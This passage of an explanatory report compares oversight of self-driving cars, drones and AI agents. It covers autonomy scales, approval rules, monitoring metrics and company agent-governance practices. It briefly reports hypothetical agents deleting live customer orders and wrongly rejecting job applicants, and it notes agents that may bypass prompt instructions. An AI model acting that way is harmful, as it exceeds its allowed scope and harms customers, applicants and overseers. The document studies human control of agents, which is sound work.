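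Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this situation before the crash. It has no numbered levels. A car counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it or the road, ready to intervene immediately. A car that needs such a person remains under ordinary driving law, however much of the steering it does. The government can authorise a car that passes this test, and a company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, then becomes responsible for how it drives. The regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation.

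While the system is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge". The term is confusing because its main legal effect is that this person is not in charge of the driving. If the car speeds or jumps a red light, the user-in-charge has committed no offence. They must still deal with matters such as insurance and children's seat belts, and they must be fit to drive because the car may issue a "transition demand". This is a request to take over within a set time, which must be long enough for them to do so. When that time runs out, they are responsible for the driving again. The car must also be able to cope safely if nobody responds. British law is stricter on this point than SAE's level 3, which leaves the human to handle that situation.

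A robotaxi with passengers in the back, or with nobody aboard, has no user-in-charge. For such journeys, the Act requires a licensed operator, which must detect problems during the trip and respond to them. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself safely without monitoring. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays crash victims and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault.

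The test is the useful part for people who supervise AI agents, because it makes the company choose between selling a system as one that needs constant watching and taking responsibility for one that doesn't. Tesla's level 2 label, by contrast, let it sell a car that did most of the driving while the driver kept the responsibility. But nobody knows yet how well the British scheme will work. No car was operating under it when Interface, a European think tank, studied it in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), and the government later planned to bring the full regime into force in the second half of 2027.

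### Two scales for agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to work without the user's involvement. Their five levels correspond to five roles for the user:

1. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over the agent's part at any time.
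3. A consultant gives preferences and expert advice while the agent plans and does the work. The user can comment and pause, but may not be able to take over.
4. An approver hears from the agent only when it reaches a risky step that someone specified beforehand.
5. An observer can only monitor.

To illustrate the levels, Feng and colleagues imagine asking an agent for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy, keeping its model and tools fixed. When the user is an operator, the user runs the searches and the agent suggests search terms. When the user is a consultant, the user sees a plan, asks for changes and answers questions along the way. Because the model is equally capable in both cases, Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can choose the level of autonomy as a design decision and need not raise it whenever a model improves. Even a program that can only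 do arithmetic has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unattended.

This separation is useful to anyone writing an oversight rule, because a law can then require a person's involvement without restricting how capable the model is. But the definition of a user includes other AI systems, whereas the driver on the SAE scale is always a person. An agent at level 4 might therefore get all its approvals from another agent.

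Interface's scale is about who pays for damage. It ranks agents by how general their functions are, who decides when and how they act, and how much of the outside world they can reach. At levels 1 and 2 the user is mostly liable. At levels 3 and 4 responsibility starts to move to the developers, who include the maker of the model and the company that built the agent around it. At level 5 the developers bear more of it, perhaps without proof of carelessness. The scale applies a principle from the British law, that whoever has control should be liable.

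Interface slightly misapplies British driving law. It reasons that the law holds users liable when they are "in charge" of a vehicle, and that users of agents at levels 1 to 3 are similarly in charge. But the Act protects the user-in-charge, as Interface explains earlier in the same paper. The paper is also inconsistent about level 3, since in its summary, responsibility begins to shift away from the user at that level. This is a serious defect in a liability scheme because many cases will probably fall in the middle.

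### An hour with a coding agent

Suppose a programmer at an online shop starts fixing a bug in the refunds page at 2:00, with a coding agent suggesting lines as she types. On Feng and colleagues' scale, she is an operator. At 2:10 she asks the agent for a plan, crosses out a step and divides up the work, which makes her a collaborator. By 2:30 the agent is writing all the code and asks her only how to round refunds in foreign currencies, so she is a consultant. At 2:40 she goes into a meeting and tells the agent to ask before it deletes anything, which makes her an approver. Her phone keeps buzzing with requests, so at 2:50 she turns them off and becomes an observer.

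At 2:20 she accepts a settings file that the agent wrote, and from then on the tests run on the shop's live database. At 2:55 the agent deletes 300 customers' orders, mistaking them for test data.

Feng and colleagues' roles describe this hour well. They show what she could do at each point, and that at 2:50 she gave up her last chance to prevent the loss. They don't determine who should pay for it, and Feng and colleagues didn't intend them to.

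Interface's scale is meant to help with that, but it works poorly here. The agent was at roughly level 5 when it deleted the orders, which suggests the developers were responsible. But the programmer had chosen that setting five minutes earlier, and the mistake that caused the loss was made at 2:20, when she and the agent were sharing the work and Interface would hold her mainly responsible. The scale's criteria also give conflicting levels. The agent could run commands and reach the database for the whole hour, so its access put it near the top of the scale even while it was only completing her lines.

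Interface foresees part of the difficulty, warning that users might carelessly pick very autonomous agents if they expected not to be held liable. It concludes that neither side should escape liability entirely. That is sensible, but a court that follows this advice must still answer the ordinary questions of negligence, such as whether it was reasonable to turn off the requests during a meeting, whether the company warned her what would happen, and why a test could reach live orders. The agent's level is at most one piece of evidence in answering them.

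A car can also change level within an hour, for example when it leaves a motorway where its level 3 system works and enters a town where it doesn't. But the manufacturer decides which roads the system works on, and a driver can't turn a level 2 car into a level 4 one from a menu. A driving mistake also tends to lead to a crash within seconds, so the mode at the time of the crash usually shows who made the mistake. For agents, a record of each action and the mode it happened in would be more useful than a level printed on the product. Interface already recommends logging an agent's decisions and handovers, and in this case the log would lead back to the settings file.

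### Why the numbers mean something on the road

A driving level is informative because so much else stays the same. All the cars do the same task. The manufacturer states the system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it works, such as a dry motorway below a certain speed. And everyone knows that a car that can't go on should generally slow down and stop somewhere out of the way.

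A general office agent has none of this. The furniture maker's agent had no single task and no stated conditions of use, and stopping it after it had sent 60 rejection letters would have left 60 applicants wrongly turned down and another 70 waiting. The owner would therefore have learned very little from a "level 4" label.

Coding agents can come much closer. If the programmer's agent had worked on a copy of the shop's software, with no connection to live data, it would have had one task (change the code until the tests pass), a bounded environment and an easy fallback, since she could have thrown the copy away. Even the observer's role would have been fairly safe. Feng and colleagues hold the model, tools and environment constant when they compare levels. A label for real products would have to state all three next to the level number, because an approver has a very different job when the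 agent can only edit text than when it can move money.

The British scheme also relies on a public authority to check each type of car before anyone may use it as self-driving. As Interface acknowledges, agents have no such check, so users must take more care in choosing one and developers must tell them more about it. This limits how far the shift in liability can carry over to agents. A British motorist can look away because the state has accepted evidence that the car is safe without supervision, whereas the user of an agent often has to rely on the seller's assurance alone.

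Levels also leave out everyone except the user. Benavides and Angulo were outside the Tesla, and no SAE level describes duties to people outside the car. Lorente and colleagues widen the comparison by drawing on research into mixed traffic, where automated cars share the road with human drivers. They distinguish six kinds of relationship between an agent and a person: passive, deterministic, assistive, cooperative, competitive and confrontational. One agent can have several at once. A self-driving taxi assists its passenger and competes with taxi drivers, whose livelihoods it threatens, and an agent that moderates a forum confronts the people whose comments it deletes. Lorente and colleagues have not yet tested this preliminary scheme on real cases, but it covers people such as the rejected job applicants, whom both five-level scales leave out.

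### What a common vocabulary could do

The Autopilot investigation is a reason to want levels. Because Tesla had classed Autopilot as level 2, NHTSA could measure it against what any level 2 system needs, which is an attentive driver and controls that keep the driver attentive. Without the shared term, the company and the agency might have spent years arguing about what kind of system Autopilot was.

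Companies that build agents for their own staff could use levels in the same way. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' five roles and requires stricter governance as autonomy rises. It cites SAE's scale as proof that levels can support both regulation and industry practice. Interface also argues that if the law expected more care from the makers of level 5 agents, developers might prefer to sell level 3 or 4 agents with real points of control, such as approval for payments.

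For now, though, there are too many vocabularies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, compares several scales that use the same words with different meanings. In a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", which means the AI contributes when a person asks it to. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the human is the consultant at level 3, and the agent asks for input. Someone who reads "consultant" in a contract could easily get the division of work backwards.

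Companies could also have the opposite incentive to the one Interface describes. If liability rises with the level, a company has a reason to claim a low one. It could add an approval button that nearly everybody clicks without reading, call the customer an approver, and leave them responsible for an agent that in practice runs alone. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how the designers intend the agent to work, which makes it easier to claim a low level. But they also propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, and that evaluators test agents together with a user instead of scoring them only on tasks completed alone. Such a test would need to measure whether users notice mistakes at the level the company has claimed. NHTSA did something similar for Autopilot, but only after the cars were on the road.

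## Why is drone law moving away from the single remote pilot?

Unlike a motorist, who supervises one car, a delivery company may have dozens of drones in the air at once, and hiring a pilot to watch each one would defeat much of the purpose of automating them. Drone law nevertheless began with one pilot per aircraft, because its drafters adapted the rules for aircraft with people on board. In August 2025 the FAA, the US aviation regulator, proposed that for flights beyond the pilot's view, the company operating the drones would be responsible for them, and the people overseeing them would not need a pilot certificate. Anyone who runs several AI agents at once has to divide their attention as people overseeing several drones do, so drones are the closest predecessor for that kind of work.

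### One pilot, one drone, in plain sight

The FAA's first general rule for commercial drones, Part 107 of its regulations, dates from 2016 and covers aircraft of up to 55 pounds. Each flight must have a remote pilot in command. The drafters copied this pilot's responsibility, final authority and emergency powers almost word for word from the rule for crewed aircraft. Software may fly the drone, but the remote pilot must be able to direct it. To qualify, a person must pass a written test on subjects such as weather and airspace, but doesn't have to take a flight test.

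Qualifying can be this easy because Part 107 limits what a remote pilot may do. A pilot may act as remote pilot for only one drone at a time and must be able to see it throughout the flight without binoculars or a camera. According to Rupprecht Law's *Beyond Line of Sight Drone Operations*, a drone nine inches across is visible as a dot from 2,578 feet away, but the pilot must also be able to tell how high it is, where it is heading and how it is tilted. According to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), the original rule also limited flights to daylight, although the FAA has allowed night flights with suitable lights since 2021.

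These limits make the pilot's responsibility workable. Someone watching a single drone can see that it is drifting towards a tree or that a helicopter is approaching, without the instruments and warnings that airliner pilots rely on.

The same limits rule out some of the most useful flights, such as inspecting a hundred miles of power line or taking medicine across a county. Companies have needed an FAA waiver or exemption to make these flights. The FAA has also waived the one-drone limit for light shows, in which a single pilot launches hundreds of drones on programmed paths. Approvals for flights beyond the pilot's sight had become common by 2023, when they reached 26,870, according to a government audit cited in Unmanned Airspace's *Parts 108 and 146*.

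### A pilot who only monitors

European drone law allowed the remote pilot a more passive role from the start. Under EU Regulation 2019/947 and the broader aviation law it builds on, the remote pilot may fly the drone by hand or, if it flies automatically, monitor its course while remaining able to change it. The regulation treats a flight as autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, an automatic drone follows a route set before take-off and needs the pilot when something unforeseen happens, whereas an autonomous drone has to handle such events by itself.

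EU law permits automatic flights in every category, but excludes autonomous flights from the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights that need no authorisation. In the riskier "specific" category, an operator normally has to name a remote pilot for each flight. If the flight is autonomous, the operator must instead make sure that each of the remote pilot's tasks is assigned to someone or something else. EU law therefore already shifts duties to the operating organisation when no individual can intervene.

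Legal scholarship from the University of Oslo has questioned whether the monitoring pilot's role is as meaningful as it looks. The doubt seems justified, because the legal distinction between automatic and autonomous flight depends on whether the pilot can intervene, not on whether the pilot would know when to. Suppose a pilot in an office watches a drone's position on a map that doesn't show a crane put up that morning. The flight counts as automatic because the pilot has a working "return home" button. Removing the button would make the flight autonomous in law without making the pilot's supervision much worse. A stop button for an AI agent raises the same doubt, since it is only useful to someone who can see that the agent is about to cause harm.

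### How many machines can one person supervise?

Researchers who study the control of robots, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, use a simple formula to estimate how many machines one person can handle. They call this number the fan-out:

number supervised = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person takes to deal with it once it needs attention.

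Suppose a delivery drone can fly for nine minutes before it needs its supervisor, who then takes one minute to check the landing spot and approve the drop. During those nine minutes, the supervisor can attend to nine other drones. The formula gives 9 / 1 + 1 = 10 drones.

Now suppose a coding agent works for 12 minutes between checks, and a programmer needs four minutes to read each batch of changes. The formula gives 12 / 4 + 1 = 4 agents. A better model might let each agent work for an hour, but an agent that works five times as long may also write five times as much code. If each check then takes 20 minutes, the programmer can still supervise only 60 / 20 + 1 = 4 agents. Drones have less of this problem, because a longer flight doesn't make the landing spot harder to check.

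If the programmer skims each hour's work in two minutes, the formula gives a much higher number, 31 agents. The formula doesn't measure how well she checks the work, so a company that used it to set staffing levels could mistake careless checking for efficiency.

The formula also leaves the supervisor no spare time. Ten drones that each need one minute in every ten take up all ten minutes, and if two need help at once, one has to wait. The delay may not matter if the waiting drone can hover safely, but it matters a great deal if its battery is low. Switching between drones also takes time, since the supervisor has to remember what each one was doing.

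Machines that run the same software may also fail together. In October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones crashed into the same crane boom in Tolleson, Arizona, within minutes of each other. AOPA (2025), the association of American private pilots and aircraft owners, declined to speculate about the cause but thought the coincidence pointed to a systemic problem. If so, a supervisor who learned of the first crash would have had only a few minutes to ground the other drones. The same risk applies to 30 agents built on one model, and a formula based on average neglect time can't account for it.

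The formula's most serious flaw is that it assumes the supervisor knows when a machine needs attention. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested how much this matters. They had people supervise four simulated military drones, with varying amounts of help from the computer, and measured how long the drones waited for the operator. Drones sometimes waited because the operator was busy with another drone or needed time to get back into the task, but they also waited because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed anything.

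When Cummings and Mitchell added these waits to the formula, the estimated number of drones that one person could control fell by up to 67%. Problems the operator hadn't noticed were the largest cause. Even in the most automated version, where the computer acted unless the operator vetoed the action, the estimate fell by 36%. These estimates are based on delays measured in one simulation, so they don't show how many real drones one person could safely oversee. But if the same 36% reduction applied to the ten delivery drones above, the supervisor could manage only six.

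A drone can detect many of its own problems, such as a low battery, a lost signal or a departure from its route, but the furniture maker's agent detected nothing wrong when it rejected 130 job applicants. The neglect time for such an agent is unknown, so nobody can calculate how many of them one person could supervise.

### The company in place of the pilot

On 7 August 2025 the FAA published a proposal to allow routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), under a new Part 108 of its regulations. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load and would fly at or below 400 feet, from sites with controlled access. They could deliver parcels, spray crops, survey land or help the emergency services. An operator with a limited fleet and low-risk flights would need a permit. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate,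 which involves a more thorough review, a formal safety management system and a training programme.

The proposal has no remote pilot in command. According to Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here*, the FAA would stop certifying individual pilots for these flights and make the operating company responsible for ensuring its staff are qualified. The company would have to designate an operations supervisor responsible for overall safety, security and compliance. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes the draft as giving this supervisor "final authority". Aviation law has long used that phrase for the pilot in command, but the supervisor is a manager who may never watch a particular flight.

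Flight coordinators would oversee the drones directly and intervene if necessary. The company would use coordinators "as needed", according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. Neither coordinators nor supervisors would need a pilot certificate, though both might have to pass a security check that includes fingerprinting. The company would have to record who was assigned to each flight, so individuals could be traced even though the company would be responsible for the operation.

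The FAA proposed to judge each plan to fly several drones at once on its merits, rather than set a fixed number of drones per coordinator. Autonomy Global (2025) reports that a company could not give coordinators more aircraft than they can safely manage. Judging plans individually is sensible, because the number one person can manage depends so much on the drone and the task. It also means safety would depend on the company's estimate of that number and on how well the FAA checks it.

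A coordinator would have much less direct control than a remote pilot. The proposal relies on highly automated drones with simplified controls, so the coordinator would give general commands through the system and could not steer by hand. The FAA argued that airman certification did not suit the drones and operations it had in mind. Pilots train to control an aircraft from inside it, but no one is aboard a drone. The agency also wanted to end case-by-case approvals. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, called routine flights beyond visual line of sight "key to realizing drones' societal and economic benefits", according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Draft Part 108 BVLOS Rule Released*.

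Bainbridge's point that skills fade without use supports part of the FAA's reasoning. A coordinator who never flies by hand would be a poor emergency pilot, whatever certificate they once earned, and the FAA's design avoids relying on that skill. The drawback is that the drone's software has to handle every emergency that a pilot might have resolved by flying manually.

### Objections from pilots and from the drone industry

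The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 39 transport unions, endorsed the objections of the airline pilots' union, ALPA. In *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), the federation points out that people on the ground still perform many of a pilot's duties in some form, such as avoiding other aircraft and monitoring displays. It wants them to have training and certification equivalent to a commercial pilot's. It also objects to the proposed five hours of supervised experience, which need not involve a real operation, because other commercial operators require at least 25 hours of actual flights with a check pilot.

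An airline pilot's training would include a good deal that a coordinator without manual controls could never use. Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, instead compared coordinators to airline dispatchers in its comments to the FAA (DroneXL, 2025). Dispatchers plan and monitor flights from an office and don't steer aircraft, but they must have 200 hours of approved training and a certificate. Pilot Institute recommended that coordinators hold the existing remote pilot certificate with an extra rating for autonomous flights beyond sight. The company would profit from such a rule, but dispatchers are still a better comparison than pilots because their job is supervision.

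Defenders of the proposal reply that operators already fly drones beyond the pilot's sight under waivers. Diana Furchtgott-Roth made this point in a comment from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry association AUVSI, called the existing system a "patchwork" of waivers and exemptions that limited the industry's growth. Past flights are evidence that the drones can work, but they are weaker evidence for dropping the pilot certificate, because a company flying under a Part 107 waiver still needs a certified remote pilot, and the FAA reviewed those operations individually.

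DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) summarises the industry's objections. Operators who currently rely on skilled pilots to take manual control feared that the rule would ground them. Small companies and police and fire departments doubted that they could afford the required safety systems and staff. An alliance of drone businesses complained that if the FAA has to approve every area of operation, the process "effectively becomes another waiver system". Dropping those approvals would probably leave too little oversight, because once nobody watches each drone, controlling where it flies becomes one of the main protections for people underneath.

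The largest dispute was over right of way. Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft. The new proposal would give drones the right of way over crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft broadcasts its position electronically or is in certain places, such as near an airport or over the most densely populated areas. More than half of about 3,100 public comments discussed this change, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026). In the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), crop-spraying pilots and companies warned that many of the proposal's provisions "severely endanger" low-flying crewed aircraft.

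AOPA objects that pilots can't avoid drones they can't see. It cites a 2017 Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study that modelled how likely a pilot flying at 60 to 160 knots near an airport was to spot a small drone. The probability was far below 50% in every case, and below 10% for drones like those hobbyists fly. AOPA also says that at least 17,000 aircraft in the United States have no electrical system, so they can't carry the standard position transmitter. It wants drones to detect and avoid every crewed aircraft in all airspace.

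Some in the drone industry reply that a drone can only avoid aircraft it can detect, and many commenters wanted crewed aircraft at low altitude to carry transmitters. Others told the FAA that equipment to detect aircraft that weren't transmitting would be prohibitively expensive and that its benefits were unproven. Both arguments show how hard the problem is, but neither helps a balloon pilot who cannot see the drone. The remote pilot would no longer watch for other aircraft, and the proposal gave part of that job to people like the balloon pilot, who had never agreed to supervise anything. A company does something similar when it lets an agent send unchecked email and relies on the recipients to report the agent's mistakes.

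The final rule could differ considerably on this point. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks to ask about position transmitters and the right of way. It said it would not consider new comments on anything else, including the pilot certificate. The agency sent a final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July, but its contents were not public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still there on 3 December, and the legal deadline for issuing it is 7 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Ryan also mentions a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that found gaps in the FAA's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

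### What replaces the pilot, and whether agents have it

The FAA's proposal makes a company legally responsible for its drone operations and requires it to obtain a permit or certificate before it flies, so the regulator knows who the operators are and can examine their plans. A law could easily make companies responsible for everything their AI agents do, but nobody issues permits for office agents. At the furniture maker, the owner would also have to act as the company, the operations supervisor and the flight coordinator. Moving responsibility from a person to an organisation changes little when the organisation has 12 employees and only one of them has ever opened the agent's settings. Small drone operators raised the same difficulty when they objected to Part 108.

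Large companies with many agents can more easily copy the arrangement, since they can appoint a supervisor, train staff and keep records. But even they may not control how their agents make decisions. ASTM's *Autonomy in Aviation* explains that the operator's staff have traditionally made operational decisions, but in autonomous flight the manufacturer's software increasingly makes them. A delivery company can answer for its training and choice of routes, yet it may be unable to find or fix the fault that sends two drones into the same crane. A business that rents an agent built on another company's model has even less access to the cause of a fault.

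Part 108 deals with this partly through the design of the aircraft. Manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards accepted by the FAA, rather than getting the traditional airworthiness certificate that an airliner needs. They would also have to set limits on how operators may use the drones, keep their test data, and track the safety of aircraft already in service. The EU's AI Act has a similar plan for high-risk AI systems, but most of its technical standards are still missing, and a general office agent has no accepted test or clear operating limits.

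Mapped airspace is easier to reproduce for AI agents. Under the proposal, a drone operator would have to tell the FAA the boundaries of its area, the approximate number of daily flights, and where the drones take off, land and load. The proposal has five categories of population density, with stricter limits over denser areas. A company can draw similar boundaries for an agent by listing the accounts it may use, the websites it may visit and the number of outsiders it may contact. But no regulator has mapped the open web by how much harm an agent could do there, and a low-risk page can be one click away from a high-risk one, such as a hospital's booking page.

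A drone flying under Part 108 would also have to broadcast Remote ID, a radio signal that gives its identity and position. Someone who saw it hovering over a school could then trace it to an operator. Standards for identifying AI agents are still at the concept stage, and some companies have an incentive not to use them, as Amazon's complaints about Perplexity and Meta suggest. The people running a website that receives a hundred strange requests often can't tell whether they come from a hundred people or one person's agent. Making the operating company responsible is of limited use to a victim who doesn't know which company to contact.

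Traffic services would take over much of what a pilot does by watching the surrounding airspace. The FAA would approve and regulate companies called automated data service providers, which would compare planned routes before take-off to prevent conflicts and then check that each drone keeps to its route. The unions doubt that rival providers would share information quickly enough with one another or with air traffic controllers, so these services are the least proven part of the scheme. AI agents have no equivalent outside a single company's systems. When an airline cancels a flight, 200 passengers' agents may all try to rebook at once, with no service to coordinate them.

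Checking a drone's route against its plan is still the most useful part of drone oversight for agent companies to borrow, because it shows the supervisor when to look. An agent could declare which accounts it will use and how many people it will contact, and separate software could alert the owner if the agent departs from that plan. This check would have caught the furniture maker's agent if it had started writing to job applicants when its task was to file invoices. But the owner had asked it to turn down the unsuccessful candidates, so its declared plan would have included 130 rejections, and the software would not have alerted the owner.

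## Which older systems do the first AI agent policies borrow from?

The first policies for AI agents borrow mostly from office procedures and computer security. They call for companies to restrict what an agent can access, have someone approve its most serious actions, and keep records. Aviation has contributed less, mainly the warning that people stop checking a system that usually works. The White House's 2026 agreement with AI companies follows the way public companies audit their accounts. All of these policies are voluntary. They seldom name the older system behind a measure, so most of these connections are inferred from similarities.

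### Singapore starts with access rights

Singapore launched its guidance for agents at Davos on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), called it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the guidance and published version 1.5 on 20 May, after more than 60 companies had commented.

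IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) has four parts. Organisations should first decide which tasks suit an agent and limit what it can do. They should then make particular people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and give its users the information and training they need.

In the first part, IMDA explicitly models one duty on how companies keep track of employees, which is by giving each one a login and a set of permissions. Each agent should have its own identity, and the records should show whether it was acting independently or for a particular user. Its permissions should normally expire, and no employee should be able to give an agent more access than the employee has. The identity should be traceable to a user, a department or a supervising agent. The last is weaker than the other two, because someone investigating a mistake would still have to find the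 person behind the supervising agent.

The framework also borrows least privilege from computer security and keeps the name. IMDA acknowledges that permission systems usually have fixed settings, whereas an agent may need different access as its task changes. It partly addresses this by having agents follow a standard operating procedure for routine work. That makes the agent more like the invoice program with its fixed script, so an administrator can again foresee what access it needs, but it gives up some of the flexibility that people buy an agent for.

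IMDA prefers software-enforced limits over instructions in the agent's prompt. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, it warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" such instructions. Terminal 3, a company in Hong Kong, uses enforced limits for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that caps the total bank transfer, and the hardware blocks any action outside the credential's terms.

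### Approval, and how to tell whether it still works

Under the second part of the framework, a person should approve four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal matter
- irreversible ones, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual ones, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
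- any that the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

IMDA does not name a predecessor here, but the list closely resembles the sign-off rules of an ordinary office. IMDA tries to give the approver some of a manager's understanding. It advises that requests be short and make the risk clear, and that approvers sometimes be able to edit the agent's plan or have to justify a decision in writing. But a request could follow all this advice and still omit the options the agent rejected.

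The framework's warning about automation bias instead draws on an idea that psychologists developed in the 1990s, largely through studies of pilots. IMDA defines automation bias as the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has performed reliably. The January version of the framework already contained the warning, and version 1.5 added ways to detect the problem. A company can track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to decide. Very few rejections, or very fast decisions, may mean that people are approving requests without reading them.

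These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because few rejections can mean either a careless reviewer or a good agent. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one of every 200 actions that need approval. Over 400 requests, a careful reviewer would reject about two, and a careless one would reject none. But there is a 13% chance that the 400 requests contain no mistakes, in which case the two reviewers would have identical records. A company could learn more by adding a few requests that it knows to be wrong, as airport security managers do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans.

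Version 1.5 also covers problems between agents that work together. For example, a customer service agent may offer refunds that another agent, set up to protect revenue, then blocks. Because a small change to an agent can have large effects elsewhere, the framework advises companies to review changes according to their risk. It also expands on the loss of "tradecraft", meaning that staff who leave routine work to agents may no longer be able to do it when the agents fail. Bainbridge made the same argument about control room operators, and version 1.5 applies it to office work. IMDA recommends training and practice but does not recommend testing whether staff have kept their skills.

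Most of the framework's case studies are companies' descriptions of their own systems, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what works. One case study is directly relevant to the furniture maker whose agent rejected 130 applicants. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, has people check decisions at the shortlisting stage as well as at the final choice. It also trains recruiters to expect that its agents may misread unusual careers. A recruiter with that training might have questioned the low ranking of the applicant who had taken two years off to care for a parent.

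### Software releases and chatbot disclaimers

The testing guidance in the third part of the framework openly builds on established software practice. Companies should try an agent in realistic conditions, release it gradually and keep monitoring it afterwards. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, did this with two coding agents in October 2025. It first gave them to its own staff, for use on low-risk systems, and did not let them connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. It was starting to release them to other agencies when IMDA published version 1.5.

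Gradual release relies on early users resembling later ones, or at least doing similar work. A trial with GovTech's developers is a poor guide to how an agent will perform for a furniture maker. Anthropic's vending machine did well in the company's own offices and badly at a newspaper, which shows that results from friendly first users can be misleading.

The fourth part borrows most clearly from chatbots. IMDA suggests that companies could make customers responsible for double-checking all the information an agent provides. That suits a chatbot's answers, but when an agent tells a customer it has cancelled an order, the customer can only confirm the cancellation. IMDA also wants users to have a human contact for reporting malfunctions, which is more realistic because it doesn't require them to catch the error before the agent acts.

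Other governments have started from the law on personal data. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has published a note on agents, and its British and Spanish counterparts have also addressed the subject, according to Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI*. European data protection law places most duties on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, so it depends less on an individual watching the agent.

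### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google adopted

OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* in December 2023, before it sold an agent that could operate a web browser. The white paper proposed seven practices, including restricting an agent's actions, requiring approval for some of them, monitoring the agent automatically and making sure someone could interrupt it. OpenAI presented them as a starting point and listed unanswered questions about each.

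Some of these ideas had become product features by the end of 2025, the cut-off date for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent worked in a company-hosted virtual computer and needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout. For some critical actions it offered a "watch mode", in which the user followed along live. It was the only agent of the 30 to sign its requests cryptographically, so websites could confirm where they came from.

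OpenAI's features plausibly borrow from several older systems. Approval at the checkout resembles a manager's sign-off, and watch mode has the user monitor the agent as a pilot monitors an autopilot. The signature identifies the agent to a website, much as Remote ID identifies a drone to someone on the ground. Staufer and colleagues point out that people can use the same chat window for harmless questions and for actions on the web, so they may not realise that a request will have real consequences. Aircraft certification rules address a similar confusion by requiring the display to show what the autopilot is doing.

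In *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025), Anthropic describes an agent as a virtual collaborator. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can read files by default but needs approval before it changes anything, and a user can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. This is roughly how a manager treats a new colleague, who gets more freedom after doing the job well for a while. It also resembles the "always allow" button on a phone. But a manager can usually tell when a routine task has become unusual, while a user who has granted lasting permission may never see an unusual request.

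Google's *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025) relies more on computer security. Its three principles are that agents should have clearly identified human controllers, limited powers and observable actions. Google adapts least privilege so an agent's permissions can change with its task. It combines fixed rules, enforced by software outside the model, with AI models that look for suspicious behaviour. The fixed rules still work when the user is not paying attention, so this is the least demanding of the three approaches for the person in charge.

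A comparison with a person can also lead to less supervision. Perplexity argues that its assistants work "just like a human assistant" when they fetch web pages for a user, so websites' rules for bots shouldn't apply to them. Yet according to Staufer and colleagues, its Comet browser agent carried out a task without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent had, and offered no easy way to redirect it midway. Perplexity used the comparison to justify access to websites, but didn't give users the opportunities to correct the agent that an employer has with a human assistant.

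### How much companies disclose

Staufer and colleagues chose the index's 30 agents from 95 candidates. They kept general-purpose agents that were publicly available, needed little setup, and came from prominent companies or attracted many users. Twelve were chat applications, five were browser agents, and thirteen were platforms that businesses use to build agents. They recorded 45 facts about each one from public documents and product demonstrations. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four entries drew substantive comments.

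Eight of the 45 facts concerned safety, evaluation and social impact. With one entry per fact for each of the 30 agents, that made 240 entries, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries.

| What Staufer and colleagues looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A published safety or trust framework | 15 |
| Documented isolation from other systems | 9 |
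| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |

The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For most of the others, customers could at best read about the underlying model, and would learn little from that about the tools and permissions another company had added to it. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items.

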